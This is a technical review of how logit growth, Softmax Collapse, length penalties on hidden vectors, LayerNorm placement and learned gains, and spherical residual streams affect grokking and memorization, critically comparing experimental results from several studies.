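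Higher precision only postpones the problem if the logits continue to grow. Van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog found in *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) that the logits of an image network without batch normalization exceeded the limits of both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic within a million updates. The gradient had vanished, which made the network seem resistant to adversarial attacks (small changes to an image designed to cause a mistake), because the attack relied on the gradient. When the researchers rescaled the logits to recover the gradient, the attack succeeded on practically every image. Rescaling the logits inside the training loss did not stop their growth.

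Collapse can also make the logits grow faster. The exact gradients on the logits sum to zero, so they cannot move the average row of the unembedding. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) show in *Grokking or Glitching?* that collapse removes the gradient on the correct logit but not on the wrong ones. The average row then drifts in the opposite direction to the average hidden vector, and the hidden vectors in turn drift away from the average row. Each drift accelerates the other, and both averages grow exponentially.

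During this growth, some margins can fall back below the collapse threshold, and the missing gradients return. Adam divides by its record of recent gradient sizes, which has become tiny by then, so it takes a very large step and the loss spikes, which is known as a slingshot. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, casting only the loss calculation to 64 bits eliminated the spikes. Applying LayerNorm just before the unembedding did not prevent them, because it normalizes each vector separately and does not stop the vectors from drifting in a common direction. The spikes started sooner with LayerNorm because it limits the length of the vectors, so a slight narrowing of the angles between them is enough to bring a margin back below the threshold.

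The spikes sometimes help networks generalize. In Liu and colleagues' networks trained on modular division without weight decay, test accuracy rose a little at each spike and reached 100% after 500,000 steps. Truong found something similar when holding the weight norm 25% above its natural value. The 32-bit runs had a collapse rate of 31% and generalized after about 25,000 steps, while the 64-bit runs had not generalized after 60,000. Rounding errors may therefore also explain why networks at the highest norms in the clamp experiment generalized sooner than the exponential law predicted.

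Softmax Collapse also occurs in language models, though on a smaller scale. In a GPT-style model with 110 million parameters, Liu and colleagues found that about 4,000 of the 130,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in each training step had a computed loss of exactly zero. Computing the loss in 64-bit arithmetic instead raised the average logit after 100,000 steps from 183 to 498. They attribute this growth to very frequent tokens, whose unembedding rows and hidden vectors lengthen each other, and suggest that low precision had partly limited it.

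### Radial inflation of hidden vectors

A network can also enlarge its logits by lengthening its hidden vectors, which Tiwari, Chauhan and Singh (2026), in *Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization*, call radial inflation. They split the gradient g on a hidden vector h into a radial part, which changes its length, and an angular part, which changes its direction:

radial part = (h·g / h·h) h,

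angular part = g − radial part.

This is the same calculation as in the orthogonal gradient, but for hidden vectors instead of weights. Tiwari and colleagues do not remove the radial part. They add a penalty to the loss that pulls the length of h toward √d, where d is the number of coordinates:

penalty = λ · (‖h‖ − √d)² / d.

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to weight decay. In the MLP, d is 512, so the target length is about 22.6. RMSNorm would give every vector exactly this length before applying its gains, whereas the penalty allows other lengths but increases the loss for them. In transformers, the penalty applies to what each layer adds to the residual stream, so the stream can still grow.

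Tiwari and colleagues derive three propositions:

1. The penalty's gradient is purely radial, so it opposes changes in length and leaves training mainly to turn the vectors.
2. When h is much longer than √d, the penalty is close to λ‖h‖²/d. If h = Wx, its average is λ · Tr(WΣWᵀ)/d, where Σ is the average of xxᵀ over the inputs and Tr adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. It therefore acts like weight decay that is strongest on weights receiving large inputs.
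3. Limiting the length of hidden vectors reduces the curvature of the loss, so training should end in a flatter solution.

Their main test was addition modulo 97, training on half the pairs. An MLP with the penalty generalized after 2,460 epochs, 6.3 times faster than the 15,540 epochs needed with a weight decay of 0.1. In a small transformer, the time fell from 8,000 epochs to 5,200, a 1.5-fold speed-up. With only 30% of the pairs, the MLP generalized after about 27,000 epochs with the penalty but did not generalize within 50,000 epochs with weight decay.

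The sixfold speed-up is uncertain. The comparison used a weight decay of 0.1, a tenth of the usual value in grokking experiments. Tiwari and colleagues also report a second time, 6,167 epochs, for what appears to be the same penalized MLP. That time would reduce the speed-up to 2.5 times. In that comparison, LayerNorm without gains took 8,000 epochs and RMSNorm 8,500, so the penalty was only modestly faster than ordinary normalization.

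The penalty also helped a GPT-style model with 10 million parameters generalize sooner on three-digit addition, reducing the average time over three seeds from 22,500 steps to 9,800. The model had six layers and LayerNorm with learned gains, and it wrote the digits in reverse order. Each step took about 9% longer, so the penalty saved slightly less computing time than the step counts suggest. In a much smaller model trained on Shakespeare's text, the penalty slightly worsened the validation loss, from 1.585 to 1.608. Tiwari and colleagues expected no speed-up there because the task has no sharp transition from memorizing to generalizing.

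The evidence for the three propositions is mixed. In the penalized MLP, the radial share of the gradient was about 0.15, on a scale where a random direction would score 1. But this gradient includes the penalty, so the low score may only mean that the penalty's inward pull cancels the outward push from cross-entropy.

The second proposition does not explain the speed-up well. Tiwari and colleagues also tested a penalty that pulls hidden vectors toward zero length. It should act most strongly on the same weights, but it took 15,000 epochs, about as long as weight decay. Either the target length matters or the two penalties differed in effective strength. The penalty reduced curvature from 42.5 to 1.4, as predicted. But the MLP with LayerNorm generalized with a curvature of 57.9, higher than that of an unpenalized network that never generalized, so generalization doesn't require a flatter solution.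 Tiwari and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational.

### Soft penalties, numerical fixes and hard bounds

These methods act at different points, and most of them leave the network some way to enlarge its logits:

| Method | What it changes | How logits can still grow |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected softmax (Barron and colleagues) | The rounding error | Freely, unless weight decay balances the growth |
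| StableMax (Prieto and colleagues) | How logits become probabilities | Freely, often into the thousands |
| Orthogonal gradient (Prieto and colleagues) | The direction of each update | By turning the weights |
| Length penalty (Tiwari and colleagues) | The length of hidden vectors | Through a larger unembedding |
| Unit-length vectors with a fixed multiplier (Yildirim) | The range of the logits | Only up to the multiplier |

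A penalty can also act directly on the logits. Prieto and colleagues found that adding the size of the logits to the loss produced grokking without weight decay. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (2026) analyzes a simple model that overfits without such a penalty. With the penalty, the model first overfits and then generalizes, and the delay between the two grows without limit as the penalty approaches zero.

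A hard bound works differently. In Yildirim's design, each logit is a cosine multiplied by a fixed temperature τ of 10. (Truong's temperature divides the logits, so Yildirim's 10 corresponds to 0.1 on that scale.) Suppose that the correct answer has a cosine of 1 and the other 112 have cosines of 0. The loss is then

log(1 + 112 · e^(−10)) ≈ 0.005.

The gradient on the correct logit is about −0.005, more than a million times larger in magnitude than in the last row of the first table. The network cannot reduce the loss further by lengthening its vectors. It can only rotate them, for example to push the cosines for the wrong answers below zero, but those cosines can't all go far below zero. If all 113 unembedding rows are spaced as evenly as possible, the wrong cosines are −1/112 and the loss is still 0.0046.

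This bound also rules out Softmax Collapse in 32-bit arithmetic. Even if every wrong answer had a cosine of −1, the margin would be 20 − log(112), or 15.3, which is below the limit of 16.6. With a multiplier of 30, a cosine of 1 for the correct answer and 0 for every wrong answer would give a margin of 25.3, and the gradient on the correct logit would round to zero.

The multiplier limits the logits only because the vectors have fixed lengths. When Prieto and colleagues divided an ordinary network's logits by 100,000, collapse came later but still occurred, because the network could keep enlarging its logits. Yildirim's LayerNorm networks with unit-length unembedding rows still memorized long before they generalized, so fixing the unembedding alone does not remove that delay.

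## Where normalization layers sit and what their learned gains do

Normalization can affect generalization without limiting the logits. A LayerNorm in front of an attention layer or an MLP can speed up grokking, have little effect on it or prevent it, depending on which inputs the LayerNorm acts on.

### LayerNorm at different positions

Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, added LayerNorm at different places in the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues analyzed. They trained each version for 10,000 epochs on 30% of the input pairs for addition modulo 113 with a weight decay of 1, and averaged the results over five seeds.

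An attention layer computes queries and keys, which determine where a position draws information from, and values, which carry that information. Pre-LN transformers normalize the input to all three together. Singh and colleagues also normalized the input to the values alone, and to the queries and keys alone.

| Input that LayerNorm acts on | Result |
|---|---|
| MLP | Generalized first |
| MLP and attention | Generalized second |
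| Attention (queries, keys and values) | Generalized third, only slightly before the network without LayerNorm |
| None | Generalized last of these four |
| Values only | Generalized much sooner than without LayerNorm, but later than with a normalized MLP input |
| Queries and keys only | Did not generalize within 10,000 epochs |

A network with LayerNorm on both the attention and MLP inputs (the usual Pre-LN arrangement) generalized later than one with LayerNorm on the MLP input alone. How quickly a network fitted its training data did not predict how soon it generalized.

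RMSNorm gave very similar results, so subtracting the mean does not seem to matter. Three-layer transformers of width 64 behaved much like the one-layer ones, but with more spikes in the loss.

Judging by their embeddings, the first four variants all reached a Fourier solution. Singh and colleagues measured how much the embedding's average strength differs between frequencies, relative to how much its strength varies within each frequency. A ratio of 1 or more indicates a clear periodic structure, and the four variants reached it in the same order in which they generalized. LayerNorm therefore changed how soon the periodic structure appeared, but not whether it appeared. The measure doesn't distinguish between the clock and pizza versions of the circuit because it covers only the embedding.

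These networks all lacked the LayerNorm that a complete Pre-LN transformer has before the unembedding, so the last hidden vector and the logits could still grow together. Normalizing the MLP's input limits at most the MLP's own contribution to the logits.

### Input length as a shortcut

According to Singh and colleagues, normalizing the MLP's input helps because it removes a shortcut. Without normalization, the MLP can use the length of its input as well as the direction, and they suggest that this helps it memorize.

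A single frequency of the Fourier circuit illustrates why length could help a network memorize. Suppose attention adds the points on the circle for the two numbers, as in a pizza circuit. For 50 + 80, the points are 95.6 degrees apart and their sum has length 1.34. For 60 + 70, they are 31.9 degrees apart and their sum has length 1.92. Both sums point in the same direction, and both questions have the answer 17. The length is irrelevant to the answer but helps distinguish training pairs. LayerNorm would remove the difference in length here. In a real network, LayerNorm equalizes only the total length over all frequencies, so some of this information would remain.

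To test for the shortcut, Singh and colleagues trained a network without LayerNorm. At each step they also computed what the training loss would be if every MLP input had length 1, without using the result to update the weights. This loss was much higher than the ordinary training loss while the network was memorizing, and it fell as the network generalized.

This suggests that the memorizing solution depends on length, but the test does not isolate differences in length between examples. Singh and colleagues' formula for the MLP has no biases, so dividing its input by 10 also divides its output by 10. Even if every input had a length of exactly 10, so that length could not distinguish examples, the test would weaken the MLP relative to the rest of the residual stream and could raise the loss. Rescaling every input to the average length would avoid this problem.

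The output of attention is proportional to the values, so normalizing the input to the values removes some of the variation in length that would otherwise reach the MLP. Networks with normalized values generalized sooner than those without LayerNorm, but later than those in which LayerNorm acted on the whole MLP input. The networks therefore generalized earlier when more of the variation in length was removed. In the networks with normalized values, the loss with length removed did not rise during memorization.

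LayerNorm also changes the gradient. As with scale-invariant weights, the gradient that passes back through LayerNorm to the hidden vector has no radial part. To separate this from the effect on the layer's output, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Layer Normalization*, built a version of LayerNorm that produces the same output but treats the mean and standard deviation as constants when computing gradients. This lets the radial part through.

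This altered version performed worse than ordinary LayerNorm without gains on six of eight datasets. On German–English translation, the quality score was 34.0 without normalization, 33.9 with the altered version and 35.5 with the ordinary one. On English–German translation, training failed both without normalization and with the altered version. LayerNorm's benefit in these translation models therefore came from its effect on gradients.

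The same could be true of grokking. Normalizing the MLP's input might help because it stops the MLP's gradient from lengthening the hidden vectors, rather than because it removes their length from the MLP's input. Singh and colleagues' experiments do not distinguish between these explanations, but experiments using Xu and colleagues' altered LayerNorm could.

### Why normalizing queries and keys can prevent generalization

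The network that failed to generalize had LayerNorm only on the input to its queries and keys. Singh and colleagues explain the failure by low attention entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a position spreads its attention. If the attention weights are p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …).

The input is two numbers followed by an equals sign. The network's answer comes from the last position, which has to collect information from both numbers. Equal attention weights on all three positions give an entropy of 1.10, equal weights on the two numbers alone give 0.69, and weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.11. Entropy was lower when LayerNorm acted on the input to the queries and keys than in the network without LayerNorm.

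Normalization can lower the entropy of attention because each attention score is the product of a query and a key, so it grows with the square of the input vectors' length. With 128 coordinates, LayerNorm gives every input vector a length of about 11.3 before the gains are applied. If the embeddings originally had a length of 1, the scores would become 128 times as large, and attention would concentrate on very few positions. A network without LayerNorm can also adjust its attention by lengthening or shortening individual embeddings. LayerNorm's gains can't do this because all the embeddings share them. Lyle and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why their transformer with LayerNorm failed.

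The network could still implement the general rule with low-entropy attention, since one of its four heads could attend to the first number and another to the second. Low entropy more likely makes the rule harder to learn. Once a head puts almost all its weight on one position, small changes in its attention scores hardly affect its output, so the gradient on those scores is tiny.

Hampton and colleagues provide some independent support. In a one-layer transformer without normalization layers, they replaced learned attention with fixed equal weights on all three positions, which gives the highest possible attention entropy. All ten networks generalized, after an average of 4,880 epochs. With learned attention, only two of ten generalized within 50,000 epochs, and those two took an average of 44,100. But with fixed weights, the network also doesn't have to learn where to attend and can't use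 attention patterns to memorize, so higher entropy may not be the only reason for the improvement.

Normalizing the attention values helped, while normalizing the queries and keys hurt. These opposing effects can explain why normalizing all three together was only slightly faster than using no LayerNorm.

This result does not count against QK-norm, which normalizes the queries and keys themselves. Singh and colleagues normalized the vectors that enter the query and key matrices, so those matrices can still produce scores of any size. In a head with 32 coordinates, QK-norm limits each score to about 5.7 before the learned gains are applied, because the dot product of two vectors of length √32 is at most 32, and the standard formula divides it by √32.

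All of Singh and colleagues' networks also had weight decay, and LayerNorm may not be enough without it. Hampton and colleagues replaced the unit-length step in Yildirim's design with LayerNorm or RMSNorm and used no weight decay. None of the 20 networks generalized within 50,000 epochs, and their best test accuracy averaged 13–14%. They may have failed because their logits could grow much larger. LayerNorm and RMSNorm made the hidden vectors about 11 times as long as in the original design, so with the same multiplier of 10 the logits could reach about 113 instead of 10. Hampton and colleagues also note that other placements or settings might work.

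### What happens without the learned gains

The gains of the last normalization layer can act as a multiplier on the logits. Singh and colleagues tested such a multiplier in their network without LayerNorm. With the learning rate fixed, a larger multiplier led to earlier generalization.

This seems to conflict with Truong's finding that larger logits delay generalization, but Truong held the weight norm fixed. The weights in Singh and colleagues' network could shrink, so a larger multiplier may have let the network reach the same logits with smaller weights.

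Singhal and Kim (2025), in *Impact of Layer Norm on Memorization and Generalization in Transformers*, studied the learned gains and offsets in larger models. They took 13 pretrained models, six Post-LN and seven Pre-LN, and trained each further on one of six text or image classification datasets. Before this training, they replaced 1% of the training labels with randomly chosen wrong ones. They trained until the unmodified models reproduced every label, including the wrong ones.

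For comparison, Singhal and Kim trained versions of the same models without gains and offsets, which they removed before the additional training began. They call this "LN removal", but the models still normalized every vector.

For each mislabeled example, a model can give the wrong label from training, the true label or some third label. Singhal and Kim call the shares of these outcomes memorization, recovery and random prediction, respectively. The table shows results for BERT, a Post-LN model that reads a whole text at once, and GPT-Neo, a Pre-LN model that generates text. Both learned to classify emotion in short texts from 16,000 training examples. With gains, both memorized all the wrong labels, so the last three columns describe only the models without gains. Muon is an alternative to the Adam optimizer.

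| Model | Wrong labels, optimizer | Test accuracy, with → without gains | Memorized | Recovered | Third label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2%, Adam | 91.7% → 92.0% | 20.6% | 76.3% | 3.1% |
| GPT-Neo | 2%, Adam | 91.4% → 84.9% | 66.9% | 16.6% | 16.6% |
| BERT | 5%, Adam | 90.4% → 91.3% | 27.0% | 66.9% | 6.1% |
| GPT-Neo | 5%, Adam | 90.4% → 82.6% | 67.5% | 11.0% | 21.5% |
| BERT | 1%, Muon | 92.0% → 92.0% | 25.0% | 62.5% | 12.5% |
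| GPT-Neo | 1%, Muon | 91.7% → 85.6% | 32.5% | 29.4% | 38.1% |

Without its learned gains, BERT gave the true label for most of the mislabeled examples, and its test accuracy stayed the same or improved slightly. Four of the other five Post-LN models behaved similarly, although RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, lost a little test accuracy. The fifth, a smaller version of BERT called DistilBERT, still memorized the wrong labels.

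All seven Pre-LN models lost test accuracy. Two of them, GPT-2 and a Pre-LN version of RoBERTa, also did poorly on the training data, so they failed to learn rather than overfitted.

Singhal and Kim conclude that memorization persists in Pre-LN models, but this result depends on the setting. When trained with Muon, GPT-Neo memorized 32.5% of the wrong labels, not much more than BERT. The models differed more clearly in what they predicted when they didn't memorize the wrong label. GPT-Neo often predicted another wrong label, while BERT usually recovered the true one.

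The pattern also appeared when Singhal and Kim had the models predict the emotion as the next word of a sentence. Without gains, BERT memorized 28% of the wrong labels and GPT-Neo memorized 51%. GPT-Neo's two test accuracies in this experiment are identical to those in the Muon experiment, so one pair may be a copying error.

The damage to Pre-LN models may arise because their other weights adapted to the gains during pretraining. Removing the gains then changes the input to every layer. Xu and colleagues trained models without gains and offsets from the start, including Pre-LN transformers for translation. Performance did not fall on six of their eight datasets, and it improved on four of those six. On English–Vietnamese translation, the score rose from 31.2 to 31.6. The version with gains had a lower training loss but a higher validation loss, which suggests that the gains contributed to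 overfitting.

Singhal and Kim present their finding as contradicting Xu and colleagues, but both can be right if Pre-LN models need gains mainly when pretrained with them. That alone would not explain why BERT, also pretrained with gains, did so well without them. BERT's gains may have been more uniform, in which case removing them would have changed the model less.

### Early layers and the gradient explanation

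Singhal and Kim also removed the gains and offsets from only the first, middle or last third of the layers. In both Post-LN and Pre-LN models, the first third usually mattered most. Removing its gains reduced memorization the most in DeBERTa, a Post-LN language model, and lowered test accuracy the most in DeiT, a Pre-LN image model.

Two models did not fit this pattern. In the Pre-LN version of RoBERTa, removing only the early gains lowered test accuracy but also reduced memorization, whereas removing all the gains had not reduced it. In DistilBERT, removing the early gains only delayed memorization, so other Post-LN models might also memorize the wrong labels if trained beyond Singhal and Kim's 40 epochs. But in ELECTRA, another Post-LN model, memorization fell as training went on, which is evidence against a mere delay there.

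To explain the results, Singhal and Kim measured the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of each LayerNorm. They call its average size on test examples the learning gradient and its average size on mislabeled training examples the memorization gradient. The learning gradient was larger in every layer, and its ratio to the memorization gradient was much higher in Pre-LN models than in Post-LN models. They infer that LayerNorm mainly supports learning in Pre-LN models, so removing its parameters damages learning. They also infer that LayerNorm matters for memorization in Post-LN models, where the two gradients are closer in size.

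A high ratio may show only that the model is very confident about the labels it has memorized. If a model gives a memorized label a probability of 99.9% and the correct label of a test example 80%, the gradients on those two logits are −0.001 and −0.2, so the second is 200 times larger in size. Singhal and Kim's proof that the learning gradient is larger uses the same difference in confidence and does not depend on any property of LayerNorm. They also trained the Pre-LN models for 70 epochs and the Post-LN models for only 40, which gave the Pre-LN models more time to become confident about the wrong labels.

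Singhal and Kim prove that an upper bound on the gradient with respect to a layer's input is highest in the first layer and does not increase in later ones. For Post-LN models, the proof assumes that the outputs of the attention and MLP layers do not vary too much. The measured gradients were also larger in early layers. In Pre-LN models, the first layer had by far the largest gradient. In Post-LN models, the gradients declined gradually, so later layers might compensate for missing early gains. This evidence about the role of early layers is only suggestive, because these gradients do not measure how much a layer's gains contribute to learning or memorization.

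### How far the two studies agree

Singh and colleagues measured how long a network takes to find an exact rule, while Singhal and Kim measured whether a model memorizes wrong labels. A network that learns modular addition can stop memorizing and still fit its training data just as well, but a model that memorizes fewer random wrong labels fits its training data less closely. BERT's improvement when its learned gains are removed therefore resembles the effect of stronger regularization and does not show that BERT would find a new rule sooner.

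The studies also changed different parts of LayerNorm. Singh and colleagues added whole LayerNorm layers, including gains, to networks trained from scratch. Singhal and Kim kept the normalization and removed the gains from pretrained models. Grokking does not require gains, since Tiwari and colleagues' MLP generalized with a LayerNorm that had none. Singh and colleagues did not test Post-LN, so there is no direct comparison of the two placements on their task.

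Even within Singhal and Kim's study, the effect of placement is hard to separate from other differences between the models. All six Post-LN models are language models that read a whole text at once. Of the seven Pre-LN models, three classify images and three generate text. Singhal and Kim acknowledge that they had no Post-LN image models to test.

The closest comparison is between RoBERTa and its Pre-LN version, both trained to classify tweets by topic. Without gains, RoBERTa memorized fewer wrong labels and lost little test accuracy, while the Pre-LN version lost much more accuracy and recovered few true labels. This supports the idea that placement matters, but the models also differ in depth, with 12 layers in RoBERTa and 24 in the Pre-LN version. The dataset has only 2,858 training tweets, so the 1% with wrong labels is about 29 examples. An appendix describes the noise as 1% of a single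 class, which would be even fewer.

The favorable Post-LN result for BERT also may not carry over to current language models. Most of them use Pre-LN, and according to *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*, some have recently adopted Peri-LN, which normalizes both the input and the output of each attention and MLP layer.

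## Holding the residual stream on a sphere

In a Pre-LN transformer, the residual stream can have any length. Yildirim built a network whose stream always has length 1, so only its direction can carry information from one layer to the next. This network generalized up to 22 times as fast as one with LayerNorm on modular addition, but it never generalized on a task involving permutations.

### How the spherical network works

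The network is a one-layer transformer with 128 coordinates in its residual stream. In place of LayerNorm it uses a projection, which divides a vector by its own length:

Π(x) = x / ‖x‖.

The network applies this before each attention or MLP layer and again after each addition to the stream. Projecting a vector that already has length 1 changes nothing, so the whole calculation reduces to four steps, where h is the stream:

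1. h ← Π(embedding)
2. h ← Π(h + Attention(h))
3. h ← Π(h + MLP(h))
4. logit(c) = 10 · cos θ, where θ is the angle between h and the unembedding row for answer c.

A layer can therefore only turn the stream. Suppose h is (1, 0) and a layer adds (0, 1). The sum, (1, 1), has length 1.41, and the projection shortens it to (0.71, 0.71), so the stream has turned by 45 degrees. If the layer adds (1, 0) instead, the projection cancels the addition. A longer output turns the stream further. Adding (0, 10) turns it by 84 degrees. The design fixes the lengths of the hidden vectors and unembedding rows but leaves the other weights free, so the size of the attention and MLP weights still affects how far a layer turns the stream.

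Yildirim omitted learned gains from the projection, along with the learned scales that let nGPT relax its constraint, so that the network could not restore the lengths that the projection removes. The hypothesis was that ordinary networks use length to separate training examples and to enlarge their logits, and that this prolongs memorization.

### Speed on modular arithmetic

Yildirim trained each version on 30% of the pairs in addition modulo 113, with ten random seeds. Every run in this table generalized:

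| Network | Weight decay | Mean epoch of generalization, η = 0.0001 | Mean epoch of generalization, η = 0.0006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | 1 | 54,160 | 7,800 |
| RMSNorm | 1 | 51,240 | 7,300 |
| Sphere | 1 | 2,400 | 1,560 |
| Sphere | 0 | 2,480 | 820 |
| Sphere with Fourier start | 1 | 2,120 | 800 |
| Sphere with Fourier start | 0 | 2,100 | 711 |

In the last two rows, ten coordinates of the embedding began as cosines and sines at the five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found. This initialization made only a small difference. Yildirim also confirmed that the spherical networks solved the task with a Fourier circuit.

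The effect of the sphere is far larger than the variation between seeds. At the lower learning rate, the slowest spherical network without weight decay took 3,200 epochs, while the fastest LayerNorm network took 32,800. Test accuracy improved smoothly in the spherical networks, but in the LayerNorm and RMSNorm networks it rose and fell repeatedly before it settled, a pattern Yildirim compares to slingshots.

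The speed-up depends on the learning rate. Without weight decay, the sphere was 22 times as fast as LayerNorm at 0.0001 but 9.5 times as fast at 0.0006, because the higher rate helped the LayerNorm network more. Slow baselines can exaggerate the benefit of a new method. *Representation Geometry Mediates Neural Circuit Formation* found that five approaches to regularization, tested with 20 seeds each, all generalized at around epoch 100 once properly tuned.

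Hampton and colleagues repeated the addition experiment at the higher learning rate, using five different splits of the data and five seeds for each. All 25 spherical networks with a Fourier start and no weight decay generalized, after an average of 768 epochs, which is close to Yildirim's 711. However, the baseline in the replication had no normalization layers, and only 8 of its 25 runs generalized within 50,000 epochs. The replication confirms how fast the spherical network generalizes, but it does not test how much faster it is than a network with LayerNorm.

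The sphere also works for multiplication, which a network can do by adding exponents. In Hampton and colleagues' experiment, all ten spherical networks learned multiplication modulo 113, after an average of 1,080 epochs. Their Fourier initialization probably contributed little, because it used frequencies in the numbers themselves, while the multiplication circuit needs frequencies in the exponents. The experiment had no baseline for multiplication, so it does not show how much time the sphere saved.

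### Hidden vectors, unembedding and multiplier

Fixing the lengths of only the unembedding rows did not remove the long period of memorization in Yildirim's LayerNorm network. Yildirim's explanation is that the network could still enlarge its logits by lengthening the residual stream vectors.

This explanation works only if the network has no normalization layer between the residual stream and the unembedding. A standard Pre-LN transformer has a final LayerNorm there, which would stop the stream's length from affecting the logits. The network could then enlarge its logits only through better alignment or through that layer's gains. Yildirim's paper does not specify whether the baseline had a final LayerNorm, and its equations for the ordinary residual stream include no normalization, so the explanation remains uncertain.

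Learned gains are also unlikely to be a general cause of delay. Tiwari and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on addition modulo 97, and the networks whose LayerNorm had gains were slightly faster than those without. They took 7,500 epochs instead of 8,000, and 4,200 instead of 5,200 with the paper's length penalty.

Hampton and colleagues compared the design's parts on addition modulo 113, without a Fourier start. The table shows the mean epoch at which runs generalized. All ten runs generalized unless the table gives another number.

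| Unembedding rows | Multiplier on logits | Free hidden vectors, decay 1 | Unit-length hidden vectors, decay 1 | Unit-length hidden vectors, no decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 1 | 44,100 (2 of 10) | 4,500 | None of 10 |
| Free | 10 | 21,900 | 2,760 | None of 10 |
| Unit length | 1 | 24,680 | 660 | 911 (9 of 10) |
| Unit length | 10 | 9,420 | 820 | 1,240 |

With weight decay, fixing the length of the hidden vectors made generalization 8 to 37 times as fast, depending on the other settings. Fixing only the length of the unembedding rows also helped, but the networks took at least 9,420 epochs to generalize. Without weight decay, no network with free hidden vectors generalized, whatever its unembedding.

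Yildirim reports that every spherical network needed a normalized unembedding to train stably. However, all 20 spherical networks in the table with weight decay and unnormalized unembedding rows generalized, so weight decay can serve the same purpose. Without either, the unembedding can increase the logits without limit.

Spherical networks take much longer to generalize when the logit multiplier is large. Hampton and colleagues trained them with unit-length unembedding rows, weight decay and eight multipliers. For multipliers between 1 and 10, the mean time to generalize stayed between 580 and 820 epochs. It rose to 2,000 at 20 and to 5,480 at 50. At 100, nine of the ten networks generalized, after an average of 7,422 epochs. That is nearly as long as Yildirim's LayerNorm networks took at the same learning rate and decay, even though the hidden vectors were on the sphere throughout. Much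 of the sphere's benefit therefore depends on keeping the logits small, in line with Truong's finding that large logits cause most of the delay at a high weight norm.

A larger multiplier sped up generalization in Singh and colleagues' network, where the weights could shrink to compensate. In the table, raising the multiplier from 1 to 10 also helped in every case with weight decay, except when the hidden vectors and the unembedding rows both had unit length. In that case, the multiplier sets how large the logits can become.

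Directions within the network may matter too. Projecting only the last hidden vector onto the sphere could test this, because it would bound the logits in the same way while letting earlier vectors vary in length.

Penalties that only pull hidden vectors toward the sphere gave mixed results. Hampton and colleagues tried eight strengths of a penalty with a target length of 1, and none of the 80 runs generalized. Tiwari and colleagues' penalty succeeded with a target of about 22.6 in their MLP. Generalization took 2,460 epochs with that target, 8,200 with half that length, and 12,300 with five times that length. The radius may therefore be important, but the two studies also applied their penalties in different places and used different output layers, so they do not show that a hard constraint is better than a soft one.

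### Weight decay on the sphere

The spherical networks generalized without weight decay, so Truong and colleagues' delay law, which describes how long decay takes to shrink the weights, cannot explain their speed. Yildirim found that adding decay at a learning rate of 0.0006 raised the mean time to generalize from 820 epochs to 1,560 and the standard deviation between seeds from 199 to 853.

A weight decay of 0.0001 made almost no difference. At that rate, it would shrink a weight by only about 21% over 2,400 epochs.

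Yildirim attributes the harm from weight decay to a conflict between lowering the loss, which calls for larger logits, and decay, which limits their growth. But decay on the unembedding rows cannot limit the logits, because the network divides each row by its length, so shrinking a row leaves the logits unchanged. Another possible cause is that decay raises the rows' effective learning rate, which could make training unstable when the learning rate is already high. Rescaling the stored rows to length 1 after every step would test this.

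Hampton and colleagues found the opposite effect with the same modulus, learning rate and number of seeds. Their spherical networks took 820 epochs with weight decay and 1,240 without it. Chance variation between ten seeds would not easily explain the difference in either study, so some unidentified detail of the set-ups probably matters. Decay did almost no harm in Yildirim's networks with a Fourier start.

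### Failure on permutations

Yildirim tested whether the sphere helps training in general by using it on a task known as S5, which involves composing permutations of five objects. The network is given two of the 120 possible reorderings and has to identify the single reordering that has the same effect as performing one after the other.

The order of the two inputs matters in this task because composing permutations, unlike addition, is not commutative. Swapping the first two letters of ABC and then the last two gives BCA, but making the same swaps in the reverse order gives CAB.

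Yildirim trained the networks on 30% of the 14,400 ordered pairs for up to 100,000 epochs. Eight of ten LayerNorm networks generalized, after an average of 39,900 epochs, and so did eight of ten RMSNorm networks, after an average of 38,250. All twenty spherical networks, ten with weight decay and ten without, reached 100% training accuracy, but their test accuracy stayed near chance.

Yildirim argues that if the sphere made training easier in general, it should have helped on both modular addition and S5. Modular addition has a solution based on circles, which suits a network that stores information as directions, while networks that learn S5 use higher-dimensional structures. Yildirim concludes that a constraint speeds up generalization when it matches the symmetry of the task, but does not claim that the sphere is fundamentally incompatible with S5.

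### Testing the symmetry explanation

The geometry of S5 gives little reason to expect a mismatch. One can write a permutation as a 5 × 5 grid with a single 1 in each row and column. Treated as a vector of 25 numbers, every such grid has length √5, so all 120 permutations lie on a sphere. The cosine between two of them is the share of objects that they send to the same position. With a multiplier of 10, the right answer would have a logit of 10 and a probability of about 80%, while the ten closest wrong answers, each one swap away, would have logits of 6. A spherical network with 128 coordinates therefore has room to represent the answers, though learning to compute them may still be hard.

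The spherical networks in the S5 experiment memorized all 4,320 training pairs using only the direction of their residual stream vectors. This also weakens the idea that networks need vector length to memorize.

Besides symmetry, the two experiments differed in learning rate and difficulty. No network learned S5 within 100,000 epochs at the learning rates used for addition, so Yildirim raised the rate to 0.001. On addition, the sphere's advantage was already smaller at 0.0006 than at 0.0001, and with weight decay it was only fivefold at the higher rate. S5 is also harder to learn, since even the LayerNorm networks took about five times as long on it as on addition at 0.0006.

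A closer comparison would use the 112 rotations and reflections of a regular 56-sided polygon, since addition modulo 113 has almost the same number of elements. Combining them is not commutative, but a network could still represent them with angles on a circle and a flip. If the sphere constraint failed on this task at a learning rate that worked for addition, commutativity would be a more convincing explanation.

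Hampton and colleagues did not repeat the S5 experiment, but they tested spherical networks with a Fourier start and no weight decay on other tasks. Only one of ten networks learned subtraction modulo 113. Subtraction isn't commutative, but it has the same circular structure as addition, because the network only has to rotate backwards by the second angle. If the sphere helped because it suits circular structure, it should have helped here too. The failure is compatible with a narrower claim that the sphere suits only commutative tasks.

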